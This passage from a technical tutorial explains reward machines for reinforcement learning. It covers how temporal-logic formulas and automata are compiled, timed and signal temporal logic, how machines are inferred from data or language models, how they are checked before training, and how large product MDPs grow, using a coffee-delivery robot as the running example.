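An automaton of this kind only accepts or rejects traces, so it needs reward values before it can serve as a reward machine. Camacho and colleagues pair each formula φ with a reward r, which the robot earns on every step where the trace so far satisfies φ, that is, on every transition into an accepting state.

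Applying this rule directly to the table rewards the robot repeatedly for one delivery. If the run continues forever at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step gives a discounted return of 10 from the moment of delivery. Camacho and colleagues avoid this by also requiring in their formula that, once the robot has coffee, it is in the office on the final step and at no other time. They define "final" as "not X true", which holds only on the last step of a trace. One step after the delivery, the office visit is no longer on the final step, so the formula becomes false and the rewards stop.

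Making u₂ a terminal state has the same effect and is easier to read. The table then matches the handwritten machine except for the {coffee, office} case. But ending the run there also ends the ban on breaking decorations. If the robot must return to its charger without an accident, the formula should include the return journey.

Several pairs can apply at once. The software compiles each formula separately, runs the automata side by side and adds up their rewards. This gives a neat way to include the penalty of −1 for a breakage:

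−1 : (not decoration) U (decoration and final)

The formula is true only at the step where the first breakage occurs, so the robot is penalized once. Running several automata in parallel can multiply the number of states, and compiling even a single formula can produce a very large automaton. Camacho and colleagues note, however, that existing tools work well in practice.

The same two steps work for any language that software can translate into finite automata, including regular expressions and the past-time version of LTL that Bacchus and colleagues used. For the coffee task, a past-time formula requires that the robot is in the office now, has been to the coffee machine and has never touched a decoration. It also requires that the robot did not have coffee on an earlier visit to the office, so the robot is rewarded only once.

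### Tasks without an end

Progression doesn't help with a patrol such as "G F A and G F B". The remaining formula is the same after every label set, because the robot must keep visiting both rooms forever. The resulting machine has only one state, so it can't record progress.

A Büchi automaton handles infinite traces with a different rule for success. It accepts a trace if the run enters its accepting states infinitely often. If A and B are separate rooms, three states are enough for the patrol:

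| State | At A | At B | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for A | wait for B | wait for A | wait for A |
| Wait for B | wait for B | round done | wait for B |
| Round done (accepting) | wait for B | wait for A | wait for A |

On the labels {A}, {}, {B}, {}, the automaton moves to "wait for B", stays there, moves to "round done" and then returns to "wait for A". A robot that completes a thousand rounds and then parks at A fails because it has entered the accepting state only a thousand times. The accepting state, "round done", has to be separate from "wait for A" because otherwise a robot that never moved would remain in an accepting state forever and pass.

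No finite record can prove that a robot satisfies such a formula, which makes it hard to choose rewards for reaching an accepting state.

This automaton is deterministic, meaning that each state and label set lead to exactly one next state. Some LTL tasks have no deterministic Büchi automaton. One is "F G charger", where the robot must eventually reach the charger and stay there. If such an automaton existed, repeated {charger} inputs would always eventually bring it to an accepting state. A trace could then alternate forever between enough {charger} inputs to reach an accepting state and a single {}. The automaton would accept this trace because it passes through accepting states infinitely often, even though the robot keeps leaving the charger.

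A non-deterministic automaton can handle "F G charger" because it may have several possible next states for the same label set. It accepts a trace if at least one sequence of transitions meets its acceptance condition. For this formula, a run can switch at any step to a state that requires the robot to stay at the charger from then on.

The right choice may depend on the future. Suppose a corridor door is open or shut with equal probability at each step, and an automaton must choose beforehand which it will be. A wrong choice ends the run. The automaton accepts every possible trace, because some series of choices is correct for each one, so the true probability of success is 1. But in an MDP, the policy must make each choice without seeing the future. It gets ten in a row right with probability 1/1,024 and is right forever with probability 0. Křetínský, Esparza and colleagues describe the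 same obstacle in verification, where fully non-deterministic Büchi automata can represent every LTL formula but are no use for calculating probabilities.

Deterministic Rabin automata avoid the problem by using a more complicated acceptance rule. *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* (Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, 2016) translates LTL directly into limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs), which can be much smaller than deterministic Rabin automata. The initial part of an LDBA may contain choices, but a run faces none after it enters the deterministic accepting part. In the paper's construction, the choice is which "always" conditions inside the formula will eventually hold, and the deterministic part checks that choice against the rest of the trace.

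For "F G charger", the initial part is a single state that allows any label set. The policy can take an extra action, usually written ε, that moves the automaton into the accepting part without reading a label. After that, any step away from the charger means failure.

Suppose the charger's latch catches the robot with probability 0.8 on each attempt, and otherwise the robot rolls off and must try again. A policy that takes the ε-action before the latch closes succeeds with probability 0.8, while one that waits until the latch has closed succeeds with probability 1. The robot can delay the ε-action indefinitely, so it doesn't have to predict whether an attempt will succeed.

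The option to wait is essential. Suppose an automaton must choose at the start whether the corridor door will be open on the next step, and is deterministic after that. It is limit-deterministic, but the policy succeeds only half the time on a task that can be completed with probability 1. Sickert and Křetínský therefore state the result on exact probabilities in MDPs for a special subclass of LDBAs in *MoChiBA*.

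The patrol of A and B needs no ε-action because the formula requires both of its "always" conditions, "G F A" and "G F B", leaving no choice between them. The three-state automaton above is already an LDBA with an empty initial part.

### Choosing between a formula and a hand-drawn machine

Formulas are easier to combine than hand-drawn machines. To keep the delivery robot out of the laboratory, a designer adds "and G not laboratory" to the formula and compiles it again. With a hand-drawn machine, the designer has to add a guard to every state and make sure it doesn't overlap with the existing guards.

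A formula also defines success independently of reward values. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* defines the value of a policy under a logical specification as the probability that the policy produces a satisfying run. A policy that delivers safely in 95 runs out of 100 has a value of 0.95, which is easier to interpret than a discounted return.

But this measure treats all successes as equal and all failures as equal. A patrol robot that visits A and B once a year satisfies "G F A and G F B" as fully as one that visits them every minute. A robot that goes round four rooms in the wrong direction scores the same as one that goes in the right direction, whereas the patrol machine described earlier gave it a third of the reward. Once a delivery has become impossible, every policy has a value of 0, so the robot has no reason to avoid the vases. A hand-drawn machine can give more reward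 for a fast delivery, less for tea than for coffee, and −1 for a breakage.

Machines and temporal-logic formulas also differ in what they can express. A two-state machine can track whether the robot has collected an even number of cups, but no LTLf formula over the proposition "coffee" can express this condition. Camacho and colleagues mention a richer logic, linear dynamic logic on finite traces, that is exactly as expressive as finite automata, though they find its syntax less intuitive. Conversely, a machine that evaluates finite runs can't determine whether a robot will stay at its charger forever.

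A formula is usually the better starting point for a task with several rules and a single definition of success. Drawing the machine is quicker if the designer cares mainly about trade-offs or the task has only two or three stages. The designer can also mix the two approaches, as Camacho and colleagues do, by writing a formula for each event that matters and assigning it a numerical reward.

### Deadlines, distances and measured quantities

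Ordinary LTL can express "before" and "after" but has no convenient way to express "within 60 steps". Metric interval temporal logic adds a time window to each operator, so F[0,60] p means that p becomes true within 60 steps. A rule for prompt service would be

G(request → F[0,60] delivered).

A timed automaton stores the elapsed time in a clock and tests it in its guards, so it doesn't need a separate state for each step of the countdown. One clock that restarts is enough for this rule, because a single delivery satisfies all the waiting requests and the oldest request has the earliest deadline.

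*Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds time windows to a limit-deterministic automaton. On a grid of 25 cells, a simulated robot must visit *a* between steps 5 and 10 and *b* between steps 15 and 20. The automaton has one state for each awaited visit and a sink for violations. Both waiting states are accepting. In an untimed patrol, this would let an idle robot pass, but here a robot that waits too long moves to the sink. On a larger grid, where the robot also senses its position imperfectly, the learned policy met the timetable in about 90% of trials.

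Wang and colleagues add a single global clock as memory, which they acknowledge limits tasks whose events need separate or overlapping windows, such as two requests that each start their own countdown. Their formula also doesn't match their automaton. They write the task as "G F[5,10] a and G F[15,20] b", which by their own definitions means that every step must be followed by a visit to a 5 to 10 steps later. The automaton requires only one visit to each place per round, and it penalizes early visits, which the formula allows. The experiments therefore test the automaton's timetable rather than the formula.

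Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with inequalities on measured quantities, such as "the distance to the vase is at least 0.3 metres". It also gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and larger if it does so by a wider margin. "Always" takes the lowest margin over time, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of its two parts. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.3 metres from the vase and eventually come within 0.5 metres of a desk. If it gets no closer than 0.42 metres to the vase and 0.1 metres to the desk, the margins are 0.12 and 0.4, so the run scores 0.12.

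The score depends on history because it uses the lowest and highest points of the whole run. Adding recent states to the robot's current state can handle this, but it becomes unmanageable when the time windows are long. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) instead builds an automaton that can split into copies, all of which must succeed. In the paper's example, a robot must reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and, from then on, return within one time unit whenever it leaves. Each departure starts a new copy with its own clock, while the original copy remains ready for the next departure.

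The memory is a list of clock values, each with a set of probabilities over the automaton's states. It needs probabilities because Bozkurt and colleagues treat readings near a boundary as uncertain. A robot at position 3.1, for example, counts as inside the region with probability 0.6 and as having left it with probability 0.4. In their worked example, one reading near the boundary and one exactly on it expand the list from one clock value to three.

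Such a list can grow without limit, so they cap its length and count anything that doesn't fit as a failure. They prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A lower return is harder to interpret because the reward is an average over the copies, so a run that has failed in one copy can still earn most of the reward.

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) presents a method that needs much less memory. Before training, it computes a "tube", a permitted region of space for each moment of the run. The tube is shaped so that any path inside it satisfies the formula. The robot then needs to know only its own state and the time, and it earns more reward the closer it stays to the centre of the tube. In one case, a small wheeled robot must remain in one area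 from second 15 to second 20, reach another between seconds 33 and 35, and avoid two obstacles. Computing the tube took about a minute and training took about an hour.

The saving comes from fixing the plan in advance. A tube that depends only on time can't represent waiting for a request that may arrive at any moment. If the formula offers a choice of two targets, as in the spacecraft task of Jagabathula and colleagues, a tube made of a single box or ball at each moment can lead to only one of them. Training also doesn't guarantee that the robot stays inside the tube. In their cart-pole test, the cart briefly left the tube, and they note that this could cause a collision where safety is critical.

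When a task involves measurements but no deadlines, the designer can leave the automaton as it is and change only the labels. The warehouse formulas of Olivieri and colleagues contain conditions on distance, weight and item number. Their software replaces each condition with an ordinary proposition and compiles the LTLf formula in the usual way. At each step, a general-purpose logic solver serves as the labelling function by checking which conditions the robot's current measurements satisfy. If the coffee machine is moved, the designer changes two coordinates in the formula instead of rewriting a detector.

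This adds nothing to the machine's memory, because each condition concerns a single moment. The full logic also allows conditions that compare a quantity's current value with its value at the next step, but in general no algorithm can decide whether a formula in that logic is satisfiable. Olivieri and colleagues leave out those comparisons and argue that rewards don't need them. Without them, the designer can express a rule such as "the tray must never tilt by more than one degree between steps" only by adding the previous angle to the robot's state.

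## Getting the automaton from data or a language model, and checking it

A designer who writes specifications by hand has to repeat much of the work for each new task. The delivery task has three propositions and two ordinary machine states, so the designer has to get sixteen combinations of state and label set right. If the robot must also collect the mail, in either order, there are four ordinary states and sixteen label sets, or 64 combinations.

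The detectors take separate work. The detector for a single proposition on one gripper needed 6,400 labelled pictures. Krug and Neider add that most standard training environments don't output labels, so a user can't apply reward machines to them without extra programming.

A temporal-logic formula reduces the machine to one line, but people often write the wrong line.

### How well people write and read formulas

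Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, describe a research talk on robot planning that opened with a short introduction to LTL containing a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The incident led them to run four rounds of surveys over two years. They used the first round, with 90 students, to find good questions. The later rounds involved 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

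Participants made more errors writing formulas than reading them. The researchers got 28% of their translations from English to LTL wrong, and both groups of students got 47% wrong. When they translated from LTL to English, the researchers got 15% wrong and the students got 23% to 24% wrong.

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out an "always". For the delivery robot, "not decoration" without the G protects the vases only on the first step. Another mistake concerned events that should happen exactly once. Someone might write "deliver exactly once" as

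F(delivered and X G not delivered),

which says only that some delivery is the last one. A robot that delivers five cups and then stops satisfies it. The correct formula is "F delivered and G(delivered → X G not delivered)". About half of the 57 students also read "until" as if its second part never had to happen.

Experts make such mistakes too. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed 24 people through a symposium on finite-trace logics for AI. The participants made mistakes in 34% of the formulas they wrote and 20% of their English descriptions, but in only 8% of their answers about whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. The conditions were demanding, since the organisers set aside 15 minutes and didn't explain the finite-trace rules. Two classes of students, fresh from lectures on both finite-trace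 and infinite-trace logic, got 21% and 25% of their formulas wrong, but only 2% to 3% of the questions about single traces.

A person who approves a specification has to consider every run it allows, which is harder than judging one trace. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a signal temporal logic formula that restricted one team's moves. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They answered 45% of the cases correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

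Participants tended to approve the specifications they saw, perhaps because they stopped after finding one winning plan. As a result, they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Showing the formula as English text or as a decision tree made no detectable difference to accuracy. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

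The task was new to everyone and they had no software to help, so 45% is not an estimate of how often engineers catch errors at work. But it does undermine the common claim that temporal-logic specifications are interpretable. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that made this claim, and none included a test on people other than their authors.

### Inferring a machine from rewards

If recorded runs include rewards, software can search for a reward machine that accounts for them, though this still requires detectors. A designer who programs the reward already knows the rule, so inference is more useful when the reward comes from a person pressing a button or from an old program that nobody wants to analyze.

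*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that alternates between guessing a reward machine and training a policy with it. Whenever the real rewards on a trace differ from the machine's, the method stores the trace as a counterexample. It then looks for the smallest machine that gives the right rewards on every stored trace, and training resumes.

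The table shows how this could go for the delivery robot, which earns 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise.

| Current machine | Contradicting trace | Predicted rewards | Real rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, always 0 | {coffee}, {}, {office} | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| One state, 1 for any office visit | {office} | 1 | 0 |
| Two states, changes on an empty step | {}, {office} | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Two states, changes on coffee | none so far | | |

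The robot first delivers coffee by chance. The smallest machine consistent with the reward has one state and gives a reward for any visit to the office. A robot trained with this machine goes straight to the office without coffee and receives no reward, which contradicts the machine.

Now the label set {office} has earned 1 in one run and 0 in another, so the machine needs a second state. The two stored traces don't determine which event should cause the change of state. Either the coffee or the empty step through the hall after it would work, and both versions have two states. If the software picks the empty step, the robot learns in training to wait a moment before entering the office. That produces a third counterexample, and only a change on coffee fits all three.

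The guesses eventually stop changing. The true machine fits every stored trace, so the smallest machine that fits them never has more states than the true one. With a fixed list of labels and rewards, there are only finitely many machines that small, and the software never returns to a rejected one because each new machine has to fit the trace that ruled out the old one. This doesn't give a useful time limit, because there can be too many machines to try. With two states, eight label sets and two possible rewards, there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, ways to fill in the table.

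The guesses may also stop changing before the machine is right. None of the three traces includes a decoration, so the stored data don't constrain how the machine responds when a vase breaks. To learn the rule from rewards, the robot has to break something, and the breakage has to change a reward. If breaking a vase earns 0 and ends the run, the smallest machine can treat the breakage like an empty step and still predict every reward correctly, without containing the rule against breakages. A detector error can instead make the software add states to explain an event that never happened.

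A reward machine that predicts every reward may still not remember what the robot needs to know to choose its actions. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a robot that can see only the room it is in. When the robot presses a button in the orange room, a cookie appears at random in the green room or the blue room, and eating it gives a reward of 1. The smallest machine that predicts these rewards correctly has a single state and outputs 1 whenever the robot eats a cookie. It doesn't record that the robot has already found the green room empty, so it can't help the robot decide where to go next.

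Toro Icarte and colleagues look for the reward machine that best predicts the next label set. The designer supplies the detectors, a collection of traces and a limit on the number of states. For each step in the traces, the software counts how many different label sets ever follow the same combination of machine state and current label set. It then adds up the logarithms of these counts and searches for the machine with the lowest total.

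Suppose the robot is in the hallway. With a one-state machine, six label sets can follow: the hallway, the orange room, and the green or blue room with or without a cookie. If the machine has recorded that the cookie is in the blue room, "green with a cookie" and "blue without a cookie" are no longer possible. The loss falls from log 6, about 1.79, to log 4, about 1.39.

The robot did much better in three test environments with machines learned this way than with several methods based on recurrent networks. The best machines came from local search, which makes small changes to a machine and keeps those that help.

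The measure favours any memory that improves prediction, whether or not the task needs it. If the limit on states is low, the software could use them to track a lift that alternates between two floors. Toro Icarte and colleagues also offer a shortcut that removes consecutive repeats from the traces. This speeds up the search but would discard the step counts needed to learn a rule such as "stay at the charger for three steps".

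### Building a machine from a planning model

A planning model lists high-level actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. For example, "deliver" requires "has coffee", and "get coffee" makes "has coffee" true. Planning software can work backwards from the goal to find a sequence of actions, and a reward machine can then track progress through that sequence.

A reward machine based on one plan may be too strict. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with bridge building in a simple crafting game. The robot can build an iron bridge by collecting wood and iron and then visiting the factory, or a rope bridge by collecting wood and grass and then visiting the toolshed. A machine based on the plan "get wood, get grass, use toolshed" requires the robot to collect the wood first, even when it is standing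 next to the grass.

A partial-order plan fixes only the orderings that matter, so the robot can collect the wood and grass in either order, but it still limits the robot to one kind of bridge. Varricchione and colleagues therefore find every partial-order plan and build one machine that accepts them all. The bridge task has two such plans, which together allow four sequences of actions. If the rope bridge takes 10 steps and the iron bridge takes 20, a final reward of 1 at γ = 0.9 is worth about 0.35 for the rope bridge and 0.12 for the iron bridge, so a robot whose machine allows only the iron bridge can't get the larger reward.

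Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy for the combined machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy for a machine based on any one of the plans. In three tasks in the crafting game, robots trained with the combined machine also earned more. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions, though they expect planning models to have few actions in practice.

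The resulting machine depends on the model of high-level actions. If the model omits a third way to build a bridge, the machine gives no credit for using it. For the delivery robot, a model with only "get coffee" and "deliver" produces a machine with no rule about vases. The designer can add "nothing broken" to the goal, but whether a vase breaks depends on the robot's exact path, which high-level actions don't specify.

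### Demonstrations and written instructions

Software can also infer a task from demonstrations. Suppose a person steers the delivery robot through ten successful runs. The smallest machine that accepts all ten traces has one state and accepts everything, because the data contain no failed runs. The software therefore needs failed runs as well, or a preference for stricter rules. But stricter rules can include coincidences in the data. If the person happened to pass the printer every time, "visit the printer" fits the ten runs as well as "never break a decoration".

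It can be hard to tell whether an inferred rule reflects the task. Siu and colleagues quote a formula that a program inferred from data. One of its conditions requires a coordinate z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. A reader can easily translate this into English, but the translation doesn't explain why the limit is 1.69.

A language model can draft a specification from an instruction in English and a list of propositions that have detectors. *ARM-FM* and *RM-VLM* use language models to help write reward machines. *ReasonSTL* (2026) trains a model to translate English into signal temporal logic, rewarding intermediate steps and giving the model access to tools. Its test problems include operators for the moment when a quantity rises above or falls below a threshold, which a translator needs to distinguish "has just arrived at the copier" from "is at the copier".

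Some errors come from ambiguity in the English. In the surveys on LTL, some students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light must change from off to on, while the researchers had meant that it would be on now or later. "Go to the charger" is ambiguous in the same way for a robot that is already there. A language model's formula will encode one reading without showing that the English allowed another.

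The model and the compiler may also define an operator differently. In *ReasonSTL*, "p until q" with a window of 10 to 20 steps requires p to hold from the present step, even before the window opens. A compiler that checks p only after the window opens will accept runs that the formula should exclude.

A language model may also use a proposition that doesn't exist, but software can catch this by comparing names. A misleading name is harder to catch. If the detector for "delivered" checks only that the robot is in the office, a formula that looks right will reward the robot even when it arrives without coffee.

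### Learning what the labels mean

All these methods assume that someone has already built the detectors, except the symbolic reward machines of Krug and Neider. Their learning algorithm starts with a one-state machine and handles counterexamples as described above. The user supplies either a list of possible guards or templates such as "x is greater than c", in which the software fills in the numbers. Training restarts with empty value tables after each new machine, so a late counterexample can mean repeating a lot of training.

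The traces may be consistent with a range of thresholds. Suppose the robot earned a reward at x = 12.4 and none at x = 11.1, with everything else equal. Any threshold between the two fits, so the software may place the office door more than a metre from its true position until the robot explores the gap.

Inequalities work for coordinates but not for camera images. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train a neural network to turn each observation into probabilities over a set of symbols, while also learning the automaton. The automaton assigns probabilities to its states too. If it is certainly in "no coffee" and the network gives a 90% chance that the latest image shows a pickup, it moves to 90% "coffee in hand" and 10% "no coffee". Because small changes to the network or the transitions produce small changes in the predicted reward, ordinary neural-network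 training can adjust both. A temperature setting controls how close the result comes to a normal machine with definite states.

Dewidar and Umili tested this method on navigation tasks, with either the robot's coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel image as input. It generally earned more reward than methods based on recurrent networks. The advantage was clearest when the robot had to avoid certain objects. They attribute this to the immediate penalty for touching one. The results changed little between 5 and 30 automaton states. However, they gave the software the true number of symbols, five, and they acknowledge that doing so is unrealistic for many real tasks.

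Rewards alone may not determine what a symbol means. When software learns the symbols and the automaton together, swapping any two symbols along with the matching transitions leaves every predicted reward unchanged. Five symbols can therefore be arranged in 120 ways that all predict the same rewards. A person can identify what each symbol means afterwards by looking at which images produce it.

Even if the designer supplies the correct machine, the network that recognises its symbols can confuse them. Suppose the task is to visit the printer and the copier in either order. A network that swaps the two still predicts every reward correctly, so more data from this task won't correct it. If the robot is then told to visit the printer, it goes to the copier. Training on both tasks together, or on a few labelled pictures, would separate the symbols.

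Other mistakes last only until the robot tries something new. If the coffee machine is in a kitchen with one door, and every robot that has entered the kitchen has fetched coffee, a network can report "coffee" at the door and still predict every reward. The first robot to turn back at the door and go to the office will earn no reward, which exposes the error. If no robot has ever touched a vase, the network can't learn from the rewards what a vase looks like.

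### Checking the machine before training

A designer can check a machine in the same way whether it came from a person, a learning algorithm or a language model. In the symposium survey, people made far fewer errors when they judged a single trace than when they wrote a formula. The checks below therefore replace the question of whether the specification is right with questions about particular runs.

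The designer first lists runs the machine should accept and runs it should reject, preferably before looking at the machine, since people tend to approve what they are shown. Suppose the instruction is "take coffee to the office and never break a decoration", and a language model produces three formulas. Each ends with "and G not decoration", which the table omits. For a hand-drawn machine, "accept" means the run ends in "delivered".

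| Trace | Should be | G(coffee → F office) | F coffee and F office | F(coffee and F office) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {coffee}, {}, {office} | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| {office}, {}, {coffee} | rejected | rejected | **accepted** | rejected |
| {}, {}, {} | rejected | **accepted** | rejected | rejected |
| {coffee}, {}, {} | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| {coffee}, {decoration}, {office} | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |

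Each bad run should break only one rule. The breakage run used to test the handwritten machine, {coffee}, {}, {decoration}, is a poor test here because the robot never reaches the office, so even a formula with no rule about vases would reject it. In the last row of the table, the robot completes the delivery, so the broken vase is the only reason to reject the run.

Formulas of the form "whenever p, then q" often allow vacuous satisfaction, where a run passes because p never happens. For example, "G(coffee → F office)" accepts a robot that stands still and never gets coffee. Software can test for this by replacing "office" with "false" and checking whether any run still passes. Here, every run without coffee or a broken decoration does. After the same change to "F(coffee and F office)", no run can pass, so the original formula does require the office visit.

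A faulty detector can cause the same problem. If the decoration detector never reports anything, every run satisfies "G not decoration". Checks on the machine can't reveal this because they start from the labels, so the designer should also drive a simulated robot into a vase and confirm that the label appears.

The next check is for unreachable states. The software starts at the initial state, follows every transition and lists the states it never reaches. It should do this once with all label sets and again with only those that can occur in the building. Suppose the designer wrote "coffee and office" as the guard from u₀ to u₁. With all eight label sets, the software reaches u₁ and misses the error. But the coffee machine and the office are in different cells, so no step produces both labels. The second search therefore shows that the robot can never reach "coffee in hand" or "delivered".

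A search in the other direction finds the states from which success is no longer possible. For the delivery task, "broken" should be the only one. If the initial state is also one of them, the task is impossible.

One mistake in the surveys can make a task impossible. Students asked to specify a light that stays on until it goes off often wrote "G(Red) U (not Red)", which requires the light to be on forever before it goes off. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, but a trace satisfies it if the light is off at the first step, because there is no earlier step to check.

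This exception could hide the mistake in a test of the delivery robot. Suppose the designer wants to forbid office visits before the coffee and writes "(G not office) U coffee" instead of "(not office) U coffee". On the test floor, the coffee machine is one step from the start, so {coffee}, {}, {office} passes. If the robot starts one cell further away, the first label set is empty. The formula then forbids the office forever, but the rest of the task requires a visit. The designer can catch the mistake by adding {}, {coffee}, {}, {office} to the list of runs that should pass.

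A task can also be consistent as a formula but impossible in a particular building, for example if the only route to the coffee machine crosses a laboratory that the robot must not enter. To detect this, the software has to search the map and the automaton together.

Finally, the software finds the shortest accepted run, and the designer restates it in plain English. For "G(coffee → F office)", the run is a single step in which nothing happens. For "F(coffee and F office)", it is a single step in which both labels hold, {coffee, office}, so the designer has to decide whether a coffee machine inside the office should count. If the search uses only label sets and moves that are possible on the test floor, the shortest run for the second formula becomes "go to the coffee machine, return to the hall, enter the office".

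The software can also look for the shortest trace on which two candidate formulas disagree. For "F coffee and F office" and "F(coffee and F office)", the shortest such trace is {office}, {coffee}. The designer then only has to decide whether a robot that visits the office and then fetches coffee has done the job. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest showing people example runs and asking them to choose among several specifications, but they didn't test whether either improves accuracy.

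*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool in which users write a formula, look at examples of what it means, and revise it if the examples don't match what they intended. Its developers used it to write formulas for dangerous driving situations and found that it helped even people with a background in logic.

The designer should rerun the whole list after each revision, because a single check can miss a change. For example, adding "(not office) U coffee" to the delivery formula leaves the shortest run unchanged, but the machine now rejects any delivery in which the robot visits the office before getting coffee.

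## The product with the robot's environment, and how large it gets

Once a machine has passed its checks, the designer has to combine it with the robot's environment, because algorithms such as Q-learning work with a single state at each step. The result is the product MDP, in which each state is a pair (s, u) of an environment state s and a machine state u.

### Building the product

Suppose the robot is in s, the machine is in u, and the robot takes action a. The environment moves to some s′ with its usual probability. The labelling function then gives the label set for the step, which moves the machine to exactly one next state, u′. Toro Icarte and colleagues write the probability of reaching the new pair as

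p′(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The reward is the one the machine gives for that step. For a simple reward machine,

r′ = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

After the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there and all further rewards are 0. The actions and the discount don't change.

A product with an LDBA also includes the ε-actions. Hau and Abate (2026) define these actions in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* as leaving the environment state unchanged.

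### Why the reward is Markovian again

The argument has four steps:

1. The formulas for p′ and r′ contain only the current pair, the action and the next pair. Given the current pair and action, earlier events therefore don't affect the next pair or the reward, so the product is an ordinary MDP.
2. The machine always starts in u₀, and each label set leads to one next state. Every run in the environment therefore matches exactly one run in the product.
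3. If the robot follows the same policy in both, matching runs have the same probability, because the machine adds no randomness of its own.
4. Matching runs earn the same reward at every step, so they have the same discounted return. Averaging over all runs gives the same expected return.

A policy that depends only on the current pair can also do as well as any policy that uses the robot's complete history. Any finite MDP with a discount below 1 has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and here the current state is the pair.

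### A corridor with three cells

In this example, a corridor has the coffee machine (C) at the west end, the hall (H) in the middle and the office (O) at the east end. It has no decorations, so the reward machine needs only the states u₀ (no coffee), u₁ (coffee in hand) and "delivered". A robot that drives into an end wall stays in its cell. The table gives the next pair and the reward for each action, then the best action and its return at γ = 0.9.

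| Pair | West | East | Best action (return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C, u₀) | (C, u₁), 0 | (H, u₀), 0 | west (0.81) |
| (H, u₀) | (C, u₁), 0 | (O, u₀), 0 | west (0.81) |
| (O, u₀) | (H, u₀), 0 | (O, u₀), 0 | west (0.73) |
| (C, u₁) | (C, u₁), 0 | (H, u₁), 0 | east (0.9) |
| (H, u₁) | (C, u₁), 0 | (O, delivered), 1 | east (1) |
| (O, u₁) | (H, u₁), 0 | (O, delivered), 1 | east (1) |

The robot earns 0 for stepping from the hall into the office in the second row and 1 in the fifth. The best action in the hall changes from west to east once the robot has coffee. If wheel slip made one move in ten fail, "east" from (H, u₁) would lead to (O, delivered) with probability 0.9 and back to (H, u₁) with probability 0.1.

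### The robot still needs labels after training

The robot needs the rewards only during training. The policy takes both the environment state and the machine state as input, so the robot has to keep running the machine after training, and the machine still needs labels.

This is easy to overlook during training in a simulator, where a program can read the exact position of every object. A detector that relies on such information won't work in a real building, so the designer has to write another that uses the robot's own sensors. The robot also has to keep the machine state through interruptions. If it restarts in the hall with coffee on its tray and the machine returns to u₀, the robot will go back for a second cup.

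### Counting the pairs

The number of pairs in the product is at most the number of environment states times the number of machine states. Suppose a robot has 10,000 poses, for example 2,500 floor cells with four headings in each.

| Task | Machine states | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 subtasks in a strict sequence | 11 | 110,000 |
| Three independent chains of two steps | 3³ = 27 | 270,000 |
| 10 subtasks in any order | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 10,240,000 |

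When ten subtasks must be done in a strict sequence, the machine only has to record how many are complete, from 0 to 10. When the order is free, it has to record which ones are complete, and ten subtasks have 1,024 subsets. When the subtasks form two-step chains, each chain has three stages (neither step complete, only the first complete, or both complete), and any combination of stages can occur.

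A robot that chooses among four actions ten times a second would need about 12 hours to try every action once in every pair of environment and machine states for the strict sequence, and 47 days for the unordered list, even if it never repeated itself. Each additional unordered subtask doubles the time. Some training methods also make one update per machine state at every step, so their computing time grows with the number of machine states. A neural network of fixed size avoids the growing table, but it still has to learn the right behaviour for each machine state.

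### From the length of a formula to the size of its automaton

A short formula can produce a large machine. The table gives the standard worst-case bounds for a formula of length n, without constants and smaller factors in the exponent.

| Translation | States |
|---|---|
| LTL to non-deterministic Büchi automaton | 2ⁿ |
| LTL to deterministic Rabin automaton | 2^(2ⁿ) |
| LTL to LDBA | 2^(2ⁿ) |
| LTLf to deterministic finite automaton | 2^(2ⁿ) |

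A non-deterministic automaton can guess which of the formula's n parts will hold from now on, and there are 2ⁿ possible guesses. A deterministic automaton may instead have to track the set of all guesses that are still possible, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) such sets. With n = 5, the bounds on the number of states are 32 and about 4.3 billion.

Progression gives the same bound for LTLf. Each remainder combines parts of the original formula using "and", "or" and "not", and n parts have at most 2^(2ⁿ) combinations that differ in meaning.

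Hau and Abate prefer LDBAs to deterministic Rabin automata partly because the Rabin automata can grow doubly exponentially and generally give a larger product. The general bound for LDBAs is also doubly exponential, but it is singly exponential for some classes of formula.

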